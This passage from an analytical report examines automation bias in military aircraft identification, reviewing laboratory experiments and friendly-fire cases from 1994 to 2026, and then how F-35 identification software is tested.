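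People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a useful system, often after too many false alarms. This is called disuse. In the earlier threshold example, a pilot who habitually dismissed half of all alarms at the low setting would respond to only nine or ten of the 20 aircraft. The high setting detected ten, so the pilot would do at least as well with the less sensitive detector. Adding alerts to prevent omission errors may therefore lead pilots to ignore alerts.

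### False alerts and missed events

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers published an experiment in which airline pilots experienced with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. In one failure, a false message reported an engine fire, with no other sign of a fire. Pilots shut the engine down anyway. When they later explained their decisions, they tended to remember signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. After a mistaken attack, investigators would need a recording of the display, because a pilot may honestly remember evidence that never existed.

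Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, from the pilots' own reports, so careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, compared people with and without an aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the symbol passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times over about an hour. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and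 that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently doubt a system and still fail to check it, so pilots' answers about how much they trust their software may not predict whether they will check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors.

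### Advice on whose aircraft it is

Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) used a task closer to a fighter pilot's. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to examine the partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation that they believed came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

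In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the average participant identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. People who can hardly do a task have good reason to accept advice, so the result is a poor guide to how trained crews would respond.

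In 2025, the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analysed the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to expose bad advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

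The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may the kind of person who goes to West Point, or the three years between the surveys. Cadets are also future army officers, and they judged pictures of aircraft, not symbols on a fighter's display.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, with an AI adviser in about 44% of them, which makes roughly 519 rounds, close to the 516 that the paper counts. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping an answer that the AI supports is not a rejection.

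In the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants tried to tell enemies from civilian allies and then received random feedback from a robot. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. They changed their minds more readily after identifying an enemy than after identifying a civilian ally. If pilots behave the same way, wrong advice that an enemy is harmless would mislead them more often than wrong advice that a friend is hostile.

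### Soldiers who preferred a human source

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments on a much larger military sample of 2,015 Israeli personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) wrote that he and his colleagues, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, had found no automation bias, but added that this was a single study with clear limitations.

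The participants knew more about military decisions than most civilians, but approving a planned strike on the ground is very different from judging a track in seconds. Someone who prefers a human source also won't necessarily catch errors, since they could approve fewer AI recommendations overall and still fail to tell the good ones from the bad.

The sample closest to F-35 crews is also the smallest. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which 13 experienced pilots of fighters such as the F-16 and F-35 used a realistic cockpit simulator. It tested whether a pilot's view of one machine affects trust in others. Skitka's students showed that trust and checking can diverge, so the experiment bears only indirectly on whether pilots would notice a false identification. Thirteen pilots are also too few to measure an uncommon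 error. If pilots accepted 10% of false identifications and each of the 13 faced one, there would be a 25% chance that none of them accepted it.

### Why checking is harder in a cockpit

Skitka's students could look at a gauge, and the cadets could look again at the aircraft. A pilot whose target is beyond visual range has no such independent check. The pilot can call for another sensor reading, but the fused identification may already include it. A pilot who follows a false identification because no contrary evidence is available has not shown automation bias, even if the result is the same. Neither more vigilance nor training to verify would have helped.

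Omission errors are even harder to catch. When the automated aid in Skitka's experiment failed to announce an event, a needle still moved into the red. But if the F-35's software merges two aircraft into one track, the second aircraft may not appear on the display at all.

Pilots also have little time to check for errors. In Frey's example of 35 aircraft, spending three seconds on each track would take 105 seconds, while the unidentified aircraft in the earlier threat-ranking example left only 22 seconds. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* applies this concern to drones that send targets to a fighter pilot. If a drone quickly produced a list that included a wrongly tagged civilian aircraft, the pilot might miss the mistake in the rush. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the arithmetic supports it.

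An aid does not necessarily give people more time to check it. The students in Skitka's study tracked the moving target no better with the aid than without it, and they found the work just as difficult. In Zhang's experiments, non-experts doing simple tasks were especially likely to over-rely on AI when decisions were difficult and after repeated use, and both conditions are common in a fighter.

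Pilots may be less likely to catch software errors as the software becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a fighter's software misidentifies one track in 200 and a pilot sees 20 tracks per flight, the pilot will meet an error about once every ten flights, and may have stopped looking for errors by then.

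### Showing confidence

Designers could show how confident the software is, so that pilots know which tracks to question. Horowitz and Kahn tested a simple version of this by describing some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. The stronger description made people slightly more likely to change their answer, by a little under two percentage points when the adviser was an AI.

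Cadets responded more strongly. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time after advice from a source labelled as well tested and 4.6% after advice from one labelled as still in testing. The paper gives two different figures for how often cadets switched overall, 6.5% and 14%, so the comparison between the labels is more useful than the rates. The advice was right or wrong at random whichever label it carried, so cadets could not use the label to judge whether to follow the advice. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless took the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

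The cadets' behaviour would be sensible if the label were accurate, but if a fighter's software is miscalibrated, showing its confidence could make well-trained pilots more likely to follow its worst errors. The experiment used one label for each adviser, whereas a fighter would show a different percentage for each track, which pilots would have to read while flying.

### Showing the evidence

A display could also show which sensors support an identification. In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between their willingness to follow the AI and their willingness to follow human officers. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. These results suggest that explanations can reduce disuse, but people who become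 more willing to accept good recommendations may also accept more bad ones, so the closed gap does not show that explanations help people catch errors.

Zhang reports mixed results for explanations in general. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to understand, especially among people who know little about AI. In a fighter, a row of green lights showing that the sensors agree might be too simple, because a navigation error can affect all the sensors.

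More information can also slow people down. In one trial at a military training site, participants on foot who had extra sensor imagery responded to threats more slowly and reported a higher workload than those without it, partly because the equipment was unfamiliar. Fighter pilots would have more practice with their displays but less time to look at them.

Another option is to help pilots gather evidence before the software recommends anything. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared finished recommendations with continuous support for 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert a flight. The pilots decided faster when they had both. Stanford (2026) describes a related "copilot" that quickly finds relevant information in an emergency. Engineers tried it with pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School in a simulator and in a Learjet 25. Airline pilots usually have minutes to decide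 on a diversion, so the same support might not speed up a decision to fire.

### Showing two identifications

Project Overwatch showed the pilot both the existing system's identification and the new model's. Skitka tested a similar choice on 70 students, who imagined flying an airliner with one damaged engine. The computer indicated that the damage was in engine 1, while the gauges indicated engine 2. Shutting down the wrong engine could be fatal. The researchers told the students how reliable each source was and varied these figures over 18 decisions.

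On average, the students did not favour the computer. When one source was more reliable, they usually followed that source. But individuals differed, and the most common patterns were to follow the computer in about 12 or about six of the 18 decisions.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not look at the other evidence, rather than because they see it and discount it. If so, showing two identifications side by side should help. Other experiments have since found that some people see contradictory readings and discount them, or look at them without taking them in.

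The students also had an advantage over a pilot because they were not flying while they decided and they knew how reliable each source was. Lockheed Martin has not published how often each of Overwatch's two identifications is right when they disagree, so a pilot who sees two different answers has little basis for choosing between them.

### Training pilots to expect errors

In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the gauge-and-map task, either alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was also taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared next to every instruction.

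| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, and learned about the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the third kind of training made a significant difference, reducing commission errors by about a third. Participants who received it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a significant effect. In the published version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick confirm that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because people can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but have to keep watching everything to catch an unannounced event.

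The pairs' results are also a reason not to assume that a two-seat fighter would solve the problem. But the second student had 75 multiplication problems to do, and students who had just met are a poor substitute for a trained crew.

Besides telling pilots about errors, instructors could let them experience some by inserting false identifications into simulator sessions and showing them afterwards which ones they missed. Laboratory work on how automation bias develops supports this method, since it suggests that one failure affects people's behaviour more than a run of correct answers. The same effect could also make pilots rely too little on the software. If it is wrong in 20% of simulated encounters but only 1% of real ones, pilots may learn to reject correct identifications. Instructors could reduce this risk by telling pilots the real error rate and mixing long stretches of correct output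 with the occasional fault.

### With the aid or without it

Much of this evidence is about cases where the machine is wrong, but pilots without an aid also misidentify aircraft. Whether to use the software should therefore depend on how people perform with and without it across all cases, including the many where it is right.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called the gap between Skitka's aided and unaided students a cause for alarm. Yet her averages show that the aided students did better overall. The middle row of the table is the difference between the other two.

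| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 | −6.2 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The benefit depends on treating all errors as equally serious. If an error on the 12 events the aid got wrong did twice as much harm as an error on the others, the loss would be 12.4, more than the gain of 11.2. The aid alone would have been right on 88 events, and students using it did hardly better, because they corrected some of its errors but made about as many of their own. The comparison is rough because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even a wrong one.

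In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants looked for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their detection or classification when they were alert. As they tired, their detection with the software did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying for crews on long missions.

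The experiments with random advice show how easily people follow errors, but not whether a good aid would help, because advice that is wrong half the time is useless on average. TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025) reported that AI software helped operators make target decisions faster during a four-day exercise, but faster decisions are an improvement only if they are at least as accurate.

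Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* takes the objection further, arguing that people are not inherently better than algorithms at identifying targets and that a last-moment human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's mistakes. Skitka's results partly support the second claim, since people often followed wrong instructions that they could have checked. But students without the aid handled almost all the faulty events correctly, so the results do not support removing the person.

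A fair test of the F-35's sensor fusion would compare its pilot with one who has the same sensors on separate displays. The second pilot would avoid some fusion errors but might miss a threat while looking at the wrong screen. None of these experiments has tested fighter pilots with both kinds of display and counted how often they attacked friendly forces or missed enemies.

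## What do real cases of mistaken identity show?

Inquiries into friendly fire show how crews act on wrong identifications in combat. Enough is known about four episodes to compare them: two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, two allied jets hit by Patriot missiles in 2003, a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in 2024, and three US Air Force jets over Kuwait in 2026. There is no public evidence that a trained model contributed to any of them. In 1994, pilots misidentified the helicopters by eye. In 2003, conventional software supplied the wrong label, and in 2024 a ship's crew decided that an aircraft marked "unknown" was a missile.

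### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. A mission director on the ground and a command team aboard an E-3 surveillance aircraft supervised flights in the zone.

The F-15s' radars showed two low, slow contacts, and the pilots queried them in two IFF modes. One mode used an unencrypted code that varied by area. The helicopters were sending the code for Turkey because their crews did not know that flights inside Iraq used a different one. In the encrypted mode, the lead pilot received a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. The Air Force's accident board could not fully explain why.

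The E-3's crew had labelled the helicopters as friendly earlier that morning but lost radar contact with them in the mountains. When the lead F-15 pilot reported his contacts, a controller answered that his display showed nothing there. A few minutes later the controller confirmed a radar contact but did not say that it was friendly, although the helicopters' IFF replies had begun to reappear on the E-3's screens. The helicopter crews heard none of this because they were on a different radio frequency from the fighters.

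The pilots then flew past to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot identified them as Mi-24 Hinds, a Soviet design that Iraq also flew. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on short wings, which made their outline more like a Hind's. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm, and took his reply, which was only that he could see two aircraft, as agreement. Both men fired about eight minutes after the first radar report.

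The Pentagon identified four failures: the pilots' misidentification, the E-3 crew's failure to intervene, poor coordination between the Army helicopters and the rest of the air operation, and the IFF failures. The pilots also had reason to expect no friendly aircraft, because the fighters were supposed to enter the zone before anyone else.

The F-15s had conventional radar and IFF, and no trained model was involved. The decision had several checks, but they were less independent than they looked. The wingman heard "Hinds" before he answered, and the pilots could take the controller's silence about friendly aircraft as a sign that there were none.

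### Two jets that Patriot classified as missiles

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that tracks objects by radar and sorts them into classes, such as aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions and would have threatened the battery itself. According to the British inquiry, the software applied fixed criteria about how an object flew, and engineers had made these broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the threat from Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado met the criteria as it descended towards its base.

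The battery also queried the Tornado and received no reply. The inquiry thought the aircraft's IFF equipment had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so it had no direct link to a headquarters with a wider view. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they took to be self-defence. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

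New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) says the inquiries from that war found failures on all sides, including insufficient training. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised too little on false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, so narrowing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented the loss.

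Both classifications came from conventional software, not machine learning, and people could read and correct the software's criteria. But a crew with a minute to act cannot inspect those criteria any more than it could inspect the weights of a neural network.

The number of friendly aircraft in the sky made even rare errors dangerous. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If software recognised all nine missiles but misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, about four of its 13 missile warnings, or nearly a third, would be false.

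### The jet that the *Gettysburg* mistook for a missile

In December 2024, the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* were in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking ships. Early on the 22nd local time (late on the 21st UTC), the carrier's jets were returning from a mission when the *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two of them within about a minute. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

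The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18F, whose pilot had used the afterburners to try to outrun it. Nobody was seriously injured.

*Gettysburg*'s display labelled both jets "unknown" rather than hostile, and the crew concluded that the first was an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's IFF system should have identified it as a friend, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several recurring faults that investigators found. Sometimes the system showed old replies or failed to show Mode 5 replies at all. It also made data association errors, failing to match IFF replies with tracks from the network through which ships share radar data.

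The ship's datalink, Link 16, had also been down from about 6 p.m. It was restored just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the missile launches. Aircraft use Link 16 to report their own positions and identities, and Task & Purpose reported deficiencies in the ship's equipment for this and in its IFF equipment. So even with the link working, the ship could have lacked the information that would have identified a friendly aircraft.

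Radar coverage had gaps too. The *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The surveillance aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar.

According to The Washington Times (2025), new operators had taken over while the jets were returning, and nobody had told them that the IFF system was faulty. The investigation attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, Air Force Times reports. Observers on the ship also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

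An operator who wrongly believes that IFF is working can greatly overestimate the chance that a contact is a missile. Suppose that one in four unidentified contacts near a carrier is a missile, that missiles never reply to IFF, and that 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply when the system works. A silent contact then has a 97% probability of being a missile. If the system is broken and no aircraft appears to reply, the operator sees the same thing on the screen, but silence is no evidence and the probability stays at 25%.

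Other evidence could have corrected the mistake. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" indicated the jets were friendly. According to TWZ, the investigators judged that the commanding officer's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that the investigators blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

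U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names only human and organisational causes: too little training together, too little cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

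People were also slow to stop the shooting once it started. A call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, but the officer on watch for the carrier group took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The second missile had left within about a minute, so only a very fast order could have prevented its launch.

The published findings do not mention machine learning. The Navy said the IFF problem affected other ships besides the *Gettysburg*. It also said it had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system, which manages a ship's sensors and weapons. Conventional software faults therefore contributed to the misidentification, but the crew made the final classification.

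### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, local time, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the American war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. The statement did not identify the weapon or explain the error.

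Many people at first suspected ground-based missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that one pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) found the account plausible based on the visible damage but could not independently confirm it.

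Nobody has published what the Kuwaiti pilot's display showed. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, but it is not publicly known whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, whether their codes were right, or whether the F/A-18 queried them. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally query first and, if they get no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by eye. That visual check should have protected the F-15Es even if their transponders were not working.

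Video that appears to show the attack makes the error harder to explain. It shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, near enough for the pilot to have identified it. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) judged the footage probably genuine, but nobody had authenticated it. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot wrongly, and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see, but he considered even this barely plausible. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) noted that a deliberate attack also remained possible, although CENTCOM's statement called the shootdowns a mistake.

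The same former pilot could accept one accidental missile launch but not three. That is a good argument against three separate accidents but a weaker one against a single mistaken belief. If a pilot has a one-in-1,000 chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy and judges each aircraft independently, the chance of making the error three times in a row is one in a billion. If the pilot instead makes a single judgement that the whole formation is hostile, the chance is still about one in 1,000. The F-15 pilots in 1994 shot down both helicopters, and the *Gettysburg* fired at a second jet within about a minute of firing at the first.

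The Kuwaiti forces also had reason to fear an attack, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), relaying the Journal's source, says the Kuwaitis were on edge when their radar detected the F-15Es flying towards them.

Later reports have strengthened the attribution to friendly fire without explaining the cause. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) again described the incident as Kuwaiti friendly fire, and Naylor's *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (2026) attributed the loss to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. On 24 September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses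 in figures it had compiled. Valduga wrote that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification.

### Was Kuwait a warning about AI?

Three days after the Kuwait shootdowns, New Lines Magazine argued that they pointed to the dangers of AI weapons. It linked the shootdowns to a dispute between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the AI company Anthropic over weapons that could kill without a human decision. The article names no AI system that took part, and it acknowledges that the cause could have been software, human error or both.

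The article suggested that a Patriot battery was the likely cause and asked why its software would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile, since the two look so different on sensors. The 2003 loss of the F/A-18 shows that this kind of confusion can happen. But later reporting pointed to a fighter pilot, probably at close range, which makes it much less likely that an automated classifier caused the shootdowns.

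The type of aircraft also makes it less likely that AI played a role. Kuwait acquired its F/A-18C and D models in the early 1990s, and The Daily Beast reported that its newer Super Hornets were not due to enter service until 2027 or 2028. An air force can add a trained model to an old fighter, as the F-16's add-on for its warning receiver shows, but there is no report that Kuwait had done so.

New Lines has better support for its claim that expensive equipment and American training did not prevent the error. That is a reason to demand evidence before trusting any identification system, including one that uses machine learning, but it does not show that AI made this mistake.

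### The causes compared

The table puts the two Patriot losses together because they involved the same system.

| Cause | Black Hawks, 1994 | Patriot, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Kuwait, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or failed IFF | Yes: wrong code, and an encrypted reply that disappeared | Yes for the Tornado: no reply | Yes: faults in the ship's system | Not known |
| Wrong classification | By the pilots, by eye | By the software | By the crew, from an "unknown" track | Apparently by a pilot, according to press reports |
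| Lost datalink or radio contact | Separate radio frequencies | Tornado: the battery had no direct link to headquarters | Link 16 outages and faulty position reports | Not known |
| Expectation of attack | Pilots expected no friendly aircraft there | Yes: crews had trained to react quickly to missiles | Yes | Probably |
| Too little time | No | Yes: about a minute for the Tornado | The crew was under pressure, but contrary evidence was available | Not known |
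| Machine learning | No | No | None reported | None reported |

IFF problems appear in all three cases where the inquiries have reported, but the fault was in a different place each time. The Black Hawks sent a wrong code, the Tornado's equipment probably failed, and the *Gettysburg* could not use replies properly, which a better transponder on the aircraft would not have fixed.

Most aircraft whose IFF fails land safely because someone has another way to recognise them. In each investigated case of mistaken identity, a second check also failed or a crew did not use it. Better identification software might help with those second checks.

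### What better software could have prevented

Software would have had the best chance of preventing the mistake in the Black Hawk case. A camera and a trained classifier could have compared the helicopters with both types during the eight minutes available. Militaries can photograph their own aircraft from every angle and with every kind of fuel tank to train such a classifier. If the designers had left out pictures of Black Hawks with external tanks, the classifier might have made the same mistake as the pilot.

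Narrower criteria and a better estimate of the local threat could have prevented some of the false classifications in the Patriot losses. The software could also have shown how uncertain each classification was and kept checking whether the object was still behaving like a missile. But with narrower criteria, the system could miss a real missile that flies in an unusual way. This trade-off exists whether engineers write the criteria or a model learns them.

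The *Gettysburg* needed software that could detect its own faults. If a working system fails to identify 5% of friendly aircraft, and the failures are independent, the chance that five friendly aircraft in a row appear silent is about one in 3 million. A shared fault is a much more likely explanation, and software could warn the crew of one without machine learning. This check would require the software to know from another source that the five aircraft were friendly, for example because it had tracked them since take-off.

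The same tracking history could identify a returning jet directly, because software that follows the jet from the carrier and back can keep it labelled friendly even if IFF later fails. The gap in the *Gettysburg*'s radar coverage could interrupt the track, and the crew would then depend on IFF again.

A fused display could also have brought together the "multiple data points" that the crew overlooked. Showing the evidence that a contact was friendly next to the evidence that it was a missile might have made it easier for a junior operator to challenge the captain. But the display would have helped only if the data reached it, and several of the ship's sources were faulty that night.

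### What software would leave or worsen

Better software cannot make up for information it never receives. The battery that shot down the Tornado would still have lacked its communications equipment, and the Black Hawk crews would still have used the wrong code. A better classifier also would not have given the *Gettysburg* more time to train with the carrier. If the Kuwaiti pilot attacked deliberately, which no one has established, correct identification would not have stopped him.

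Expectation is harder to assess. A classifier does not become frightened after an attack, so its judgement could be steadier than a crew's. But its answer also depends on the base rate that people supply, which was 25% in the example of the silent contact. If someone raised that rate to 75% after a day of heavy attacks and the IFF system was broken, the classifier's answer would stay at 75%, and the screen would present that person's expectation as the machine's finding.

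A more confident label could also have made the *Gettysburg*'s error worse. The crew could at least see from the label "unknown" that the system had not identified the jet. A classifier without an "unknown" option might have labelled it a cruise missile with high confidence, since a jet returning to its carrier flies towards the ships as an attacking missile would.

Faster software would not necessarily give people more time. If it identified a threat in one second instead of ten, a commander could use the other nine to check the identification or could fire nine seconds earlier. The Patriot crew had learned to fire quickly, and the British inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado.

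### The cases that nobody publishes

All these episodes became public because aircraft were shot down. Even the *Gettysburg*'s narrow miss and its targeting of a third jet were revealed by an investigation that followed a loss. Some near misses do reach the press. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* mentions a German warship that fired at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea in February 2024 and failed to bring it down. But militaries have little reason to publish the many occasions when a crew doubted a label, checked it and held fire.

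Without those occasions, the table cannot show how much each cause raises the risk. Suppose that IFF failed in 80% of shootdowns. If it fails on 5% of all flights, a shootdown is 76 times as likely when it fails as when it works. If it fails on 40% of flights, as it might in a crowded war zone, a shootdown is only six times as likely. The inquiries report how often IFF failed in shootdowns, but not how often it fails across all flights.

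The same gap affects any judgement of software. If an identification system prevented 20 mistaken shootdowns and caused one, the public record would show only the one it caused. The table also omits enemies that a cautious crew let through, because inquiries into friendly fire do not count them.

The cases also apply only partly to the F-35. A ground battery and a ship's crew made the decisions in three of the confirmed losses, and the F-15s of 1994 had nothing like the F-35's fusion engine. No published inquiry describes an F-35 pilot who fired at friendly forces because the fused picture was wrong. This does not show whether the software prevents such errors or F-35 pilots have had few chances to make them.

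## How can anyone tell whether the system is reliable enough?

Testers can seldom check the F-35 software's identifications in combat, so the case for trusting the software depends mainly on tests, whose results are only partly public.

### From the laboratory to a mock battle

Engineers first run new software in a laboratory, where generators feed simulated sensor signals into the aircraft's computers. They can repeat a test exactly and they know what every signal represents, so they can easily find signals that the software has mislabeled. But the tests cover only the signals that the engineers thought to generate.

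A flying testbed is a larger aircraft that carries the fighter's sensors and computers. For the F-35, Lockheed Martin converted a Boeing 737, which had room for engineers to monitor the software. Such flights expose the sensors to real weather, terrain and radio interference, but an airliner cannot manoeuvre like a fighter or avoid radar detection. Test pilots then fly the fighter itself with the software on board. During these developmental flights, engineers fix whatever fails and send the aircraft up again.

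In operational trials, military crews use the aircraft as they would in a war. A joint American, British and Australian team runs these trials for the F-35. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, distinguishes small, tightly controlled tests of single functions from trials within large exercises, where the F-35 works with many other aircraft. Both can use unfinished software. Dedicated operational tests generally use the final software, and crews fly whole missions while testers vary the number of enemy aircraft and missile sites. DOT&E relies on these dedicated tests to judge how well the F-35 would fight.

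The aircraft in a mock battle need instruments that determine which aircraft have hit which and immediately remove those that were hit from the fight. Without them, an aircraft that should count as shot down might keep sending tracks to its formation, and the fused picture would look better than it would in a war. DOT&E wants eight fully equipped F-35s for each dedicated trial. Because some are always out of action, the programme has to equip about 12, and DOT&E did not expect it to have enough.

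DOT&E reports that modern missile systems and American aircraft can reach beyond the airspace available at even well-equipped test ranges. The Pentagon therefore built the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River in Maryland, where pilots in simulated cockpits face large numbers of modern threats, at densities that DOT&E says open-air ranges could not reproduce. They fly a software model called F-35 In-a-Box, which DOT&E describes as running an equivalent of the real jet's software. The F-35 finished its initial operational testing there in September 2023, but the detailed results remain classified.

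DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", but that testers must keep comparing simulations with physical tests. Simulations are most useful for scenarios that cannot be flown live, and these are also the hardest to check. If a range cannot reproduce a dense air defence, testers have no live flight against one to compare with the simulation. They can check parts of the simulation separately, such as one radar against one aircraft, but they have to assume that the model combines the parts correctly.

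The simulator also has to be updated as the aircraft changes. The version that matches the latest TR-2 software, 30R08, was due to receive formal approval for operational testing during fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. After that, the programme planned to fund only two more versions of the aircraft model under its initial Block 4 contract.

### What testers found in fiscal 2025

In March 2026, the Pentagon's test office published its findings for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. Developers were working on two lines of F-35 software, one for the older TR-2 computers and one for the newer TR-3. The table covers the last three TR-2 releases.

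| Release | Versions planned | Versions needed | First developmental flight to squadron use | All planned capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months, still unreleased | No |

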